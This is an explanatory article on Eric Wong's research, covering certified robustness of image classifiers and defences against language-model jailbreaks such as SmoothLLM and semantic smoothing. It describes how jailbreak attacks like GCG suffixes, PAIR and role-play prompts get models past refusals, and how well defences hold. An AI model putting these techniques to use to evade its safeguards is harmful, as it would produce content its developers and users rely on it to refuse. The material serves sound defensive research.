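# Eric Wong on provable robustness and defending language models against jailbreaks

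## Who is Eric Wong, and what is a robustness guarantee?

Eric Wong is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how to make machine-learning systems reliable and prove that they are. As a doctoral student, he and his adviser, Zico Kolter, built some of the first neural networks that came with a proof that, within stated limits, no small change to an input could alter the network's answer. At Penn he turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. He and colleagues there developed a defence against jailbreaks (SmoothLLM), an automated way of finding them (PAIR) and a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences (JailbreakBench).

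A developer who wants to promise that a system will behave can try to prove it or test it. Wong obtained proofs for image classifiers. Proofs are hardest to get for language models, and his work on them has relied on tests and on guarantees that hold only under assumptions. His career is therefore a useful case for judging how much assurance mathematics can provide in AI safety.

### Career and collaborators

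According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), Wong spent nine years at Carnegie Mellon University, first for a degree in computer science and mathematics and then, from 2015 to 2020, for a PhD in machine learning with Kolter. In 2017 he, Alnur Ali and Kolter published a fast general-purpose method for convex optimization, the mathematics of problems in which any solution at least as good as its near neighbours is the best there is. Wong and Kolter drew on the same mathematics for the certified defence they built soon afterwards, which won the best-defence prize at a security workshop of the 2017 NeurIPS conference. Wong also tried the approach on truck engines at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and 2020, where he built a neural network that stands in for a sensor in the fuel injection system and verified the network's worst-case error under conservative estimates of sensor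 noise.

Wong then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Aleksander Mądry at MIT before joining Penn in the autumn of 2022. In Penn Engineering's *In the Spotlight*, a profile from his first semester, he said the university's ASSET Center, which works on safe and explainable AI, drew him there. He was still an assistant professor in July 2026, according to the Penn Engineering directory entry *Eric Wong*. His group, Brachio Lab, works on debugging machine learning, according to his University of Pennsylvania homepage. The lab works with cosmologists and surgeons, who need guarantees they can understand and use.

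His main Penn collaborators on jailbreaks are Alexander Robey, Patrick Chao, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. Robey was first author on SmoothLLM, and Chao was first author on PAIR and JailbreakBench. Hassani and Pappas co-wrote all three. Wong, Robey, Hassani and Pappas also worked together on a 2025 benchmark for stopping covert misuse, according to a University of Pennsylvania publication list.

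Wong's recent work has moved towards explaining why safeguards fail. In March 2026, he presented a theory at Columbia University that starts from a single-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models (Columbia Data Science Institute, *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series*, 2026). The theory traces rule-breaking to attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of a prompt influences what the model writes next. He and his students then used this finding to develop InstaBoost, a method that increases the model's attention to the user's instructions while it writes. It takes five lines of code.

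Wong also works on topics other than security. Rao, You, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-SciFy*, compiled 2.8 million scientific claims from 400,000 abstracts of research grants. His security work has received funding, and Schmidt Sciences' *Eric Wong* describes a 2024 fellowship for making generative AI robust against misuse. In a statement on his Future of Life Institute profile, *Eric Wong*, he asks which safety problems are solvable at all against a highly capable adversary.

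### Adversarial examples and permitted changes

A computer stores a greyscale picture of a handwritten 3, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A neural network reads the list, computes a score for each digit from 0 to 9, and returns the digit with the highest score. Someone who carefully chooses which pixels to brighten or darken a little can make the network return an 8, even though a person still sees a 3.

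The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*, a research statement from his MIT years, Wong notes that targeted changes can cut a system's accuracy to 0%. He takes this as a sign of general unreliability, since a model that gives very different answers to two nearly identical inputs is hard to trust on either.

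Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker can do, so researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. Some attackers have a full copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel affects each score, while others can only submit images and see the answers. The changes an attacker may make define the perturbation set, which is all the altered versions of an input that the model should withstand.

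The usual choice for images is a norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance ε of the original. There are several ways to measure the distance. In the version called ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"), only the largest single change counts, so for an original picture x the ball is

B(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }.

With ε = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 may take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. All 784 pixels may change at once, each independently up or down.

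The ball only roughly captures which images look the same to a person. Sliding the whole 3 one pixel to the left flips some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to white, a change of 1, which is ten times the allowed amount. The shifted picture is therefore far outside the ball, even though people would still see a 3. Wong concedes this in his statement, where he attributes the popularity of this kind of noise to "its simplicity and accessibility" and says that it misses most of the changes that occur in the physical world.

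### Why surviving attacks is weaker than a proof

If a developer runs every known attack on the picture of the 3 and the network still classifies it as a 3 each time, the developer has learned only that those attacks fail. The ball contains infinitely many pictures. Even the extreme ones, with every pixel at either end of its permitted range, number 2 to the power of 784, or roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros, which is too many to test. Wong describes the burden of proof as stacked against the defender, who has to rule out every adversarial example, while an attacker needs only one.

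A certificate rules them all out. It is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the model's answer. To see how it differs from a test, define the margin at a picture x′ as

m(x′) = (score for "3") − (highest score for any other digit).

The network answers "3" wherever the margin is above zero, so the smallest margin in the ball determines whether any picture there can change its answer. An attack tests particular pictures and reports the lowest margin it finds, but the true minimum may be lower. A certificate provides a lower bound, a calculated number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the ball. If that number is above zero, the ball contains no adversarial examples, regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge of the network.

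Calculating the exact minimum would be better still, but nobody did this for networks of useful size. Wong explains in his statement that the formal verification methods of the time could handle only small networks because the work grew combinatorially. He and Kolter settled for a bound that a computer could calculate in reasonable time, and trained the network to improve it.

The price is that a missing certificate proves nothing either way. Say a classifier faces 1,000 test pictures. It gets 60 of them wrong once the best available attack has done its work, and for 900 it has a certificate for the correct answer. Its true worst-case error rate then lies somewhere between 6% and 10%. The 40 pictures in the middle are undecided, because the attack may be too weak or the proof technique too loose. A better attack could raise the lower figure, but no attack that stays inside the ball can push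 the error past 10%. This ceiling, the share of test inputs without a certificate for the correct answer, is the robust error bound. (The word "correct" matters: a network that calls every picture a 3 never changes its answer, and one could certify it perfectly.)

By the time Wong wrote his statement, researchers had good reason to distrust the lower figure. They had kept proposing "robust" models and reporting that attacks failed on them, and then others had broken those models. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner documented the pattern in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Many attacks follow the gradient, a calculation of which small change to each pixel would hurt the model most. A defence can spoil that calculation, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step with no usable slope. Attacks that rely on the gradient then fail and the model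 looks robust, but the adversarial examples still exist and a different attack could still find them. Wong cites the paper to support his remark that stronger attacks had broken "the vast majority of proposed defenses", and cites a 2020 follow-up by Florian Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that this kept happening.

Wong's certified defence had already won its workshop prize in 2017, so these failures don't quite explain why he turned to proofs for the 2018 paper. That paper and the one by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner both came out at ICML the following summer. He wanted to escape the arms race that they then documented so thoroughly. In his statement, Wong says he created the first provably robust network with "unbreakable" guarantees, and a footnote acknowledges concurrent work by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. "Unbreakable" is fair for changes inside the perturbation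 set, but the guarantee doesn't cover the shifted 3, which is outside it.

The arms race has since spread to language models. Researchers including a fellow of MATS, an AI safety research programme, tested 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

### Jailbreaks, and why the image proofs do not transfer

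Early attacks on text models looked much like attacks on images. Brachio Lab's *SmoothLLM* (2023), a blog post on the group's defence, lists swapped synonyms, typos and substituted characters, all small changes meant to make a model err. In the paper behind the post, also titled *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) describe jailbreaks, in which an adversary gets a language model to generate objectionable content despite its developers' efforts to align it with human intentions. The attacker wants the content itself, such as instructions for building a bomb.

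One well-known technique, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a plain harmful request. It uses the gradients of a model whose inner workings the attacker can see to decide which pieces of the suffix to swap, and repeats this until the model tends to comply. The resulting suffix is usually gibberish. In Penn Engineering's *AI Can Write a Wedding Toast or Summarize a Paper*, Robey explains that safety filters generally block the bare request, but adding the nonsense often gets it through. Researchers measure attacks by their success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains the content. According to the lab's post, GCG's rate on one standard set of requests was 98% against Vicuna, an openly available model, and 28.7% against GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. These figures are only for those 2023 models, not newer ones.

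An added suffix looks like a small change to a prompt, but certifying a ball around a prompt is difficult because text is discrete. A norm ball of images is convex, meaning that the pixel-by-pixel average of any two images in the ball is also in the ball. Convexity is a large part of what lets a mathematician bound a network's scores over the whole ball without checking every image in it. Two sentences have no such midpoint, because a character is an "a" or a "b" and can't be changed by 0.1.

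One can instead count changed characters and define the perturbation set as every prompt within, say, ten edits of the original. This definition is precise, but it tracks meaning poorly. Deleting "not" takes a few keystrokes and can reverse an instruction. Translating a request into a rare language, which the lab's post lists among the popular jailbreaks, changes almost every character but keeps the meaning. An attacker also doesn't have to keep the changes small. Someone altering a picture of a 3 has to leave it looking like a 3, but a jailbreaker can write the whole prompt from scratch, with a cover story several paragraphs long.

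Researchers therefore separate attacks that tamper with a prompt's characters or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) from semantic attacks, which work through the prompt's meaning. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou, Robey and colleagues (2025), including Wong, described early defences against token-based attacks as promising. They knew of no earlier defence that worked against semantic attacks without unduly reducing the model's ordinary performance.

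The output causes as much difficulty as the input. The picture of the 3 has ten possible answers, one of which is right, and a computer can check which one the network gave. A chatbot can return any text, and "harmful" has no agreed formal definition. An outline of how explosives work might be fine in a chemistry lesson and alarming elsewhere. In practice, a judge, either a person or a program, has to read each response and mark it as a jailbreak or not. Any theorem about "harmful output" is then about what that judge marks as harmful, including the judge's mistakes.

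Jailbreak defence also has no obvious equivalent of the robust error bound's requirement that answers be correct. The lab's post illustrates this with two joke defences, one that returns nothing whatever the prompt and one that randomly changes every character of the prompt before the model reads it. Both stop every jailbreak, but nobody would use either, so the lab asks that a defence also preserve the model's ability to write realistic, useful text. This is sensible, but "useful" is no easier to define formally than "harmful", and a developer has to measure usefulness separately, on ordinary tasks.

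Robey and colleagues attached a certificate to SmoothLLM, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. The certificate assumes k-instability, meaning that a jailbreak suffix fails once at least k of its characters change. An image certificate needs no such assumption because it covers every image within a set distance of the original, regardless of how an attacker produced it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that k-instability rarely holds in practice.

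## How did Wong prove image classifiers robust, and what did the proofs leave out?

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) found a way to calculate a lower bound on the margin without solving a large optimization problem for every image. They then trained networks to raise this bound.

### From the norm ball to a bound on the margin

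The method applies to networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and a ReLU replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so relu(z) = max(0, z).

Each picture in the ball produces a list of scores when fed through the network. Wong and Kolter call the set of all these lists the adversarial polytope. Each ReLU can put a bend in the set, so it is generally not convex, and finding its lowest margin exactly means searching through combinations of ReLUs being on or off.

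Wong and Kolter therefore enclose the collection in a larger, convex one. Suppose that over the whole ball the sum entering a particular ReLU stays between ℓ and u. If both are positive, the ReLU passes its input through, and if both are negative, it returns zero. Neither case needs an approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, they replace the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle around it. With ẑ for the number going in and z for the number coming out, the triangle is

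z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The triangle contains every pair (ẑ, z) that the ReLU can produce and some that it can't, so the resulting bound may understate the classifier's robustness but never overstate it.

All the constraints are now linear, so finding the lowest margin is a linear program, a well-understood type of optimization problem. A picture of a 3 needs nine of these programs, one for each wrong digit, and has a certificate if all nine minimums are positive. But each program has a variable for every unit in the network, and solving nine for every picture at every step of training would take far too long.

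Duality avoids this problem. Every linear program that minimizes something has a companion problem, its dual, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the true minimum, even if that solution isn't the best one. Wong and Kolter showed that the permitted solutions take the form of a second network, almost identical to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. A single backward pass through this network, from the scores to the pixels, gives the bound. Each ReLU that needs a triangle also needs a slope between 0 and 1, which they set to u/(u − ℓ). They compute ℓ and u with the same dual method, one layer at a time.

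A network with a single input number shows what this shortcut can cost. Let its margin be

m(x) = 0.6 + relu(x) − 0.5·relu(x + 1),

with x = 1 and ε = 2, so an attacker can pick any value from −1 to 3. Below zero the first ReLU is off and the margin is 0.1 − 0.5x. Above zero it is 0.1 + 0.5x. The worst case is x = 0, where the margin is 0.1, so the input is robust.

To bound the margin without knowing this, note that x + 1 lies between 0 and 4, so the second ReLU just passes it through. The first ReLU has ℓ = −1 and u = 3 and needs the triangle. Calling its output z, the margin is 0.1 + z − 0.5x. The three methods of bounding it then give different answers:

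- The full linear program uses both lower edges of the triangle, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, and finds the exact minimum of 0.1.
- The shortcut uses one sloping line, z ≥ 0.75x, because u/(u − ℓ) = 3/4. The margin is then at least 0.1 + 0.25x, which falls to −0.15 at x = −1. The bound is negative, so there is no certificate. (A slope of 0.5 would have given 0.1.)
- Bounding each ReLU separately is cruder still. The first could be as low as 0 and the second as high as 4, which gives −1.4, although no single x does both.

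Wong and Kolter could accept a loose bound because they trained the network on the bound itself. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to improve its scores on each picture. They adjusted the weights to improve the worst-case scores from the dual instead, and standard training software could do this because every step of the calculation has a gradient. After they trained a network on handwritten digits, few of its ReLUs still needed a triangle, and the shortcut's bound came very close to that of the full linear program. For networks where the gap matters more, Wong and colleagues later built a linear programming solver that runs on graphics processors.

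### The first results

Wong and Kolter's main test was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1. An ordinarily trained network misclassified 1.07% of the test pictures, but 81.68% after they were altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly nudges the pixels in the most damaging direction while keeping the picture inside the ball. The network trained on the bound misclassified 1.80% of the unaltered pictures and 4.11% under PGD, and its robust error bound was 5.82%. For the 1.71% of pictures between those last two figures, PGD found no error, but the proof could not rule one out.

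Robust training reduced accuracy more on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, ordinary error rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the robust error bound was 34.53%. Training was also slow, taking about five hours on one graphics processor for the MNIST network and requiring between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training.

The certificate can also screen new, unlabeled pictures by checking whether any change within ε could alter the network's answer. If someone alters a correctly classified picture within ε so that the network misclassifies it, this check always flags the altered picture, but it also flags some unaltered ones.

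Wong's claim to have built the first provably robust network needs some qualification. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko had published provable guarantees in 2017, for two-layer networks and changes measured by straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). They trained on a stand-in for their bound and not the bound itself. The concurrent method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang did train on a bound, but it also covered only two layers. Their MNIST guarantee was 35% error, against 5.82%. On networks as small as theirs, Wong and Kolter report that neither method was better overall, since their own had lower robust error but higher ordinary error. Wong has a stronger case for a narrower claim he also makes, to the first formally verified convolutional network on standard vision benchmarks. (Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters and were then the usual choice for vision.)

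### Larger networks and a flaw in the cascades

The computation the method needed grew with the square of the number of units. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation and extended the method to modern network designs. It derived the dual of each type of layer separately, so software could assemble the bound for a whole network. This let the method handle skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow.

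The slowest part of computing the bound is a sum of absolute values. An attacker gains ε times the absolute slope of the margin at each pixel, so the calculation has to add up all those slopes, and repeat this for every ReLU whose limits it needs. Wong and colleagues estimated the sums instead. They multiplied the slopes by random numbers from a Cauchy distribution and added up the results. Over repeated draws, the median absolute value of this total equals the sum of absolute slopes. A few dozen draws give a usable estimate, and the computing time then grows only in proportion to the network's size. The estimate can't prove that a classifier is robust, but they needed it only for training and could calculate the exact bound afterwards.

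With these changes, a single network reached a robust error bound of 3.67% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the bound was 46.11% at ε = 2/255 (two brightness levels out of 255), compared with a previous best of 80%.

The paper's headline figures, 3.1% and 36.4%, are lower and come from cascades. A cascade is a sequence of networks, each trained on the pictures that the earlier ones could not certify. It returns the answer of the first network that can certify its answer. On CIFAR-10, using a cascade raised ordinary error from 31.72% to 35.93%, which Wong and colleagues presented as a tradeoff for a better guarantee.

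The guarantee was not valid. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that a cascade's certificate can be wrong even when every certificate from its individual networks is right. Suppose the first network can't certify a picture of a 3, but the second certifies it as a 3. The cascade then outputs "3" with a certificate. But the ball may contain an altered picture that the first network certifies as an 8. The cascade outputs "8" for that picture without using the second network.

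Mangal and colleagues then attacked cascades that Wong's group had released. One MNIST cascade gave correct, certified answers on 96.33% of the test pictures but classified only 11.17% correctly under attack. The best single network in it had sound certificates for 95.54%. The drop on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from a reported 64.87% to 58.15% for one cascade. They did not test the cascade behind the 36.4% figure, because their version contained only one network, but that cascade used the same faulty rule. Only the single-network error bounds in Wong's paper, 3.67% and 46.11%, therefore remain valid.

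### Training on attacks instead of bounds

Most work on robustness used adversarial training, which takes less computation. It attacks each training picture and teaches the network to classify the altered picture correctly. Since an attack can miss the worst case, this method minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter's method can prove robustness because it minimizes an overestimate instead.

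Wong also worked on adversarial training, which usually runs a multi-step attack on every picture, with a gradient calculation at each step. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), he, Leslie Rice and Kolter revisited single-step attacks, which researchers had considered too weak to train on. According to Wong, training time fell from days to minutes.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter found a reason to doubt much of the field's reported progress. An ordinary network usually keeps getting better on new pictures, or at least no worse, as training continues. In adversarial training, robustness on new pictures peaks and then declines, even as robustness on the training pictures keeps rising. Stopping at the peak therefore produces a more robust network than training to the end. Once the researchers accounted for this, older methods did about as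 well as newer ones, which meant that part of the apparent progress had come from choosing a good moment to stop training.

If networks fail because they memorize their training images, more images should help. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports large robustness gains from adding images made by generative models trained only on the original training set. Even unrealistic random images helped somewhat.

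A network can withstand strong attacks and still be very hard to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a modern verifier on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. The network withstood a strong set of standard attacks on 73.26% of test pictures, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 pictures it was run on, with up to ten minutes for each. The network may well be robust on most of the rest, but nobody can currently prove it.

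### Certified accuracy in 2026

The best recent methods combine the two kinds of training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked pictures, and also train it on a provable bound. They check the finished network with a slow, precise verifier that splits undecided ReLUs into separate "on" and "off" cases.

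They train on the crude kind of bound that gave −1.4 in the example above, which Wong and Kolter had dismissed as "essentially vacuous". In one small random network, a score that actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85 had crude limits of −11.68 and 13.47. But De Palma notes that training on the loosest bounds produced the best networks, because these bounds change more smoothly as the weights change. Even a bound that is useless on a random network can become tight once the network is trained to satisfy it.

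The table compares the single networks from 2018 with those from 2026. In each cell, the first figure is the ordinary error and the second is the robust error bound.

| Test and ε | Wong and colleagues, 2018 | Melis and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08% / 3.67% | 0.75% / 1.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 14.87% / 43.10% | 1.15% / 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 31.72% / 46.11% | 20.79% / 34.92% |
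| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.33% / 78.22% | 46.31% / 64.16% |

Certifying digit classifiers is close to solved, but certifying photograph classifiers is still difficult. At 8/255, a change that is still hard to see, the 2026 network has certificates for only 35.84% of CIFAR-10 pictures. It also gets 46.31% of unaltered pictures wrong, against 26.45% for its teacher, which has the same architecture but essentially no certificates. Making the network certifiable therefore lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 20 percentage points. SortNet, a specialized design that limits how quickly its scores can change, has certificates for slightly more pictures, 40.39%, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports 41.78% for it with generated training images. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified only 14.12%, even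 at 1/255.

SortNet belongs to a family of networks that are certifiable by design. Their builders fix a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input. A picture with margin m is then certified against every change of ℓ2 length up to m/(√2·L), a bound that can be calculated from one ordinary run of the network. This approach has reached much larger models, with a billion parameters in *LipNeXt* (2026), but size alone has not closed the gap. When the developers enlarged their models further using extra generated data, ordinary accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell.

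These designs also don't carry over easily to the transformers behind language models. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because the input helps set the weights that the network then applies to that same input. They know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies behind SmoothLLM, works with any architecture, but its guarantees for images hold only with a chosen probability, and each answer takes many runs.

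### Changes that a norm ball leaves out

Wong and Kolter acknowledged at the end of their paper that real attacks need not stay inside a norm ball. Other researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, and image classifiers with simple rotations and shifts. Wong and Kolter expected the sets of such changes to be highly non-convex, which would prevent the method from using convex optimization, its main mathematical tool.

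Wong spent much of the next three years on other perturbation sets. In 2019 he, Frank Schmidt and Kolter proposed measuring changes by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness moves and how far. Shifting the 3 one pixel to the left takes it far outside the ℓ∞ ball, but it is a modest change in Wasserstein distance because all the brightness moves only one pixel. They also developed a fast way to pull an altered picture back into a Wasserstein ball, which an attack like PGD must do at every step.

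A second problem is that robustness to one type of change may not carry over to another. A network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) has certificates on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, but its accuracy falls to 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. The certificates are correct, but they don't cover the changes this attack makes. In 2020 Wong, Pratyush Maini and Kolter worked on this problem by training networks against the union of several perturbation sets.

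Some changes to a picture, such as fog or evening light, are too complicated to write as a formula. In 2021, Wong and Kolter proposed learning the perturbation set from examples of the change. A generative model learns to produce altered versions of a picture, and the attacker may choose any version within the model's permitted range. Wong reports that the learned sets carry over to new data and that developers can use existing robust training methods on them. A norm ball defines exactly which pictures it contains, but those may not be the pictures that matter. A learned set is closer to real outdoor conditions, but any guarantee over it covers only the fog that the model can generate, and only tests can show how well that matches real fog.

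## How well do his jailbreak defence and tests hold up?

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and their Penn colleagues released in October 2023, began with an observation about GCG, an attack that adds a gibberish suffix to a harmful request. They took suffixes that had worked on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and randomly changed some of the characters. At almost every level they tried, from 5% of the characters upwards, this at least halved the attack's success rate. For some kinds of change, 10% was enough to bring it below 1%. A request with a few typos is still readable, so random changes ought to hurt the suffix more than an ordinary question.

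### Voting over damaged copies

A company running a chatbot doesn't know which prompts carry a suffix, or where it starts. SmoothLLM therefore damages every prompt, and all of it:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random, by replacing scattered characters, replacing a consecutive run of them, or inserting new ones.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Have a judge program mark each response, and take a majority vote.
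5. Return one of the responses that agree with the majority.

If the model refuses seven of ten copies of an attacked prompt and answers the other three with bomb instructions, the user sees a refusal. The method needs only the model's answers, so a developer can apply it to a closed model without retraining.

Robey and colleagues tested the defence on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two early versions of Claude. GCG's success rate fell below 1% on all of them. The researchers tried a range of values for N and q on each model and reported the best combination, but the choice seems to matter little against GCG. With N = 10 and q = 5% throughout, GCG still succeeded only about 1% of the time on the four models they compared. A much simpler filter, which rejects text that a language model finds improbable, did just as well.

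SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an automated red-teaming method that Wong's group introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) and that often finds a jailbreak in fewer than twenty queries. PAIR's prompts are in ordinary, readable language, so they contain no gibberish for SmoothLLM to break. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, the text of the SmoothLLM paper reports a 29-fold reduction, but its table shows a fall from 76% to 12%, which is about sixfold. PAIR's average success rate across four models was still lower against SmoothLLM (21%) than against the filter (36%).

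### The cost in queries and answer quality

SmoothLLM runs the model N times for each prompt instead of once. Even with N = 2 and 10% of characters replaced, it cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, and the lab describes SmoothLLM in a blog post as "a cheap defense for an expensive attack". That comparison slightly favours SmoothLLM, because an attacker can reuse a suffix, while the defender has to run the model N times for every prompt, including harmless ones.

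Damaged prompts also get worse answers. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence. With q = 5% and N = 20, it scored 70.3% when the damaged characters were consecutive and 64.3% when they were scattered. Scattered damage stops GCG more reliably, but on OpenBookQA, a four-option test, it lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 24.8%, about what guessing would give. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the original prompt once the damaged copies have passed the vote. They report that it can avoid the loss on an instruction-following test with similar robustness.

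The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. GCG can't target SmoothLLM directly because it needs gradients, and SmoothLLM's random character changes have none. So the researchers ran GCG on a differentiable stand-in and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM, where they worked no better than ordinary ones. This is fairly weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because many image defences that spoiled gradients were later broken by other attacks.

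PAIR needs no gradients, so an attacker can run it directly against the defended system. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, and PAIR's success rate against SmoothLLM rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5.

### What the certificate covers

SmoothLLM's certificate is a probability that the defence holds against a given attacked prompt. Let α be the chance that one randomly damaged copy defeats the attack. The damage to each copy is independent, so the vote works like N tosses of a biased coin, and the defence holds if at least half of the copies defeat the attack:

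P(defence holds) = Σ C(N,t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Here C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. With N = 11 and α = 0.8, the probability is about 0.99. With α = 0.3 it is about 0.08, worse than the 0.3 from a single copy. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so the defence works only if α is above a half.

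To calculate α, Robey and colleagues used k-instability, the assumption that a suffix stops working at k changed characters. Their attacked prompts for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 96 of them in the suffix. Damaging 10% of such a prompt means picking 16 characters, and on average about nine of them fall in the suffix. If eight changes are enough to break the attack, α comes to about 0.8. (The formula for α in the paper miscounts the ways in which the damaged characters can fall in the suffix, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra give the correct count. The mistake would make α far too small. The paper's graphs show high probabilities, so it is probably only in the write-up.)

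The guarantee is hard to apply because it depends on k, the number of characters that must change before an attack fails, and nobody can tell k from looking at a new prompt. Robey and colleagues calculated the probability of a successful defence only for assumed values of k (2, 5 and 8). The image certificates did not depend on an unknown like this.

K-instability is plausible for gibberish that a computer has tuned character by character. But a prompt that persuades through its meaning, such as a long role-play, doesn't depend on any short string. Changing 16 letters leaves the role-play readable, so α may be close to zero, in which case the probability that the defence holds is also close to zero.

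### Later attempts to repair the guarantee

If k-instability were true, an attack's success rate would drop to zero once enough characters had changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured the rate on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters each, and found a gradual decline instead. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered changes, the success rate after k changes was close to

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

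which levels off at 1.3%. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

Their November 2025 certificate therefore allows for some remaining risk by assuming that once at least k characters of the suffix change, the attack still works with probability at most ε. (This ε is not the size of a norm ball.) The chance α is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that k or more of the changes land in the suffix. For ε = 0.05, the curve above gives k = 6.

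This fits the evidence better, but the curve is an average over many prompts. A 5% average could mean that every suffix still works in one damaged copy in twenty, in which case voting removes nearly all the risk. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty still works after almost any damage, and voting does nothing to stop it. A developer also has to refit the curve for each model and attack, and the certificate assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

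Lin and colleagues dispensed with k in May 2026 and asked how large α has to be. They used Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random outcomes, to show that the defence holds with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

For 95% confidence with N = 11, α has to be at least 0.87. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but it is somewhat conservative, since the exact formula already gives 99% at α = 0.8. More seriously, the theorem can't show that α is high enough for any particular attack. They assume that α rises at least in proportion to the damage, at a rate they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is only an upper limit on change, so it can't ensure that α rises at all. The word "guaranteed" in their title is justified for the voting step, but only if α is already known.

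### Rewriting prompts instead of damaging them

In 2024, Ji and colleagues, including Wong, proposed semantic smoothing to address SmoothLLM's loss of quality. They kept the copies and the vote but replaced the random typos with rewrites that preserve meaning. The model itself produces seven kinds of rewrite: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting.

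Different rewrites suit different prompts. A spelling correction removes much of a GCG suffix but barely changes a fluent PAIR prompt, while a summary may remove the fictional setting that made a PAIR prompt work. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt, rewarding the network when the language model refused jailbreaks and when it answered ordinary questions correctly. Semantic smoothing does not provide a certified guarantee of robustness.

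Lin and colleagues combined the two ideas in their disrupt-and-rectify defence, which damages each copy and then rewrites it into normal text, using the same seven kinds of rewrite. The table gives their results on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. In the last two rows, a trained network chose the rewrites. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column is the share of ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly.

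| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
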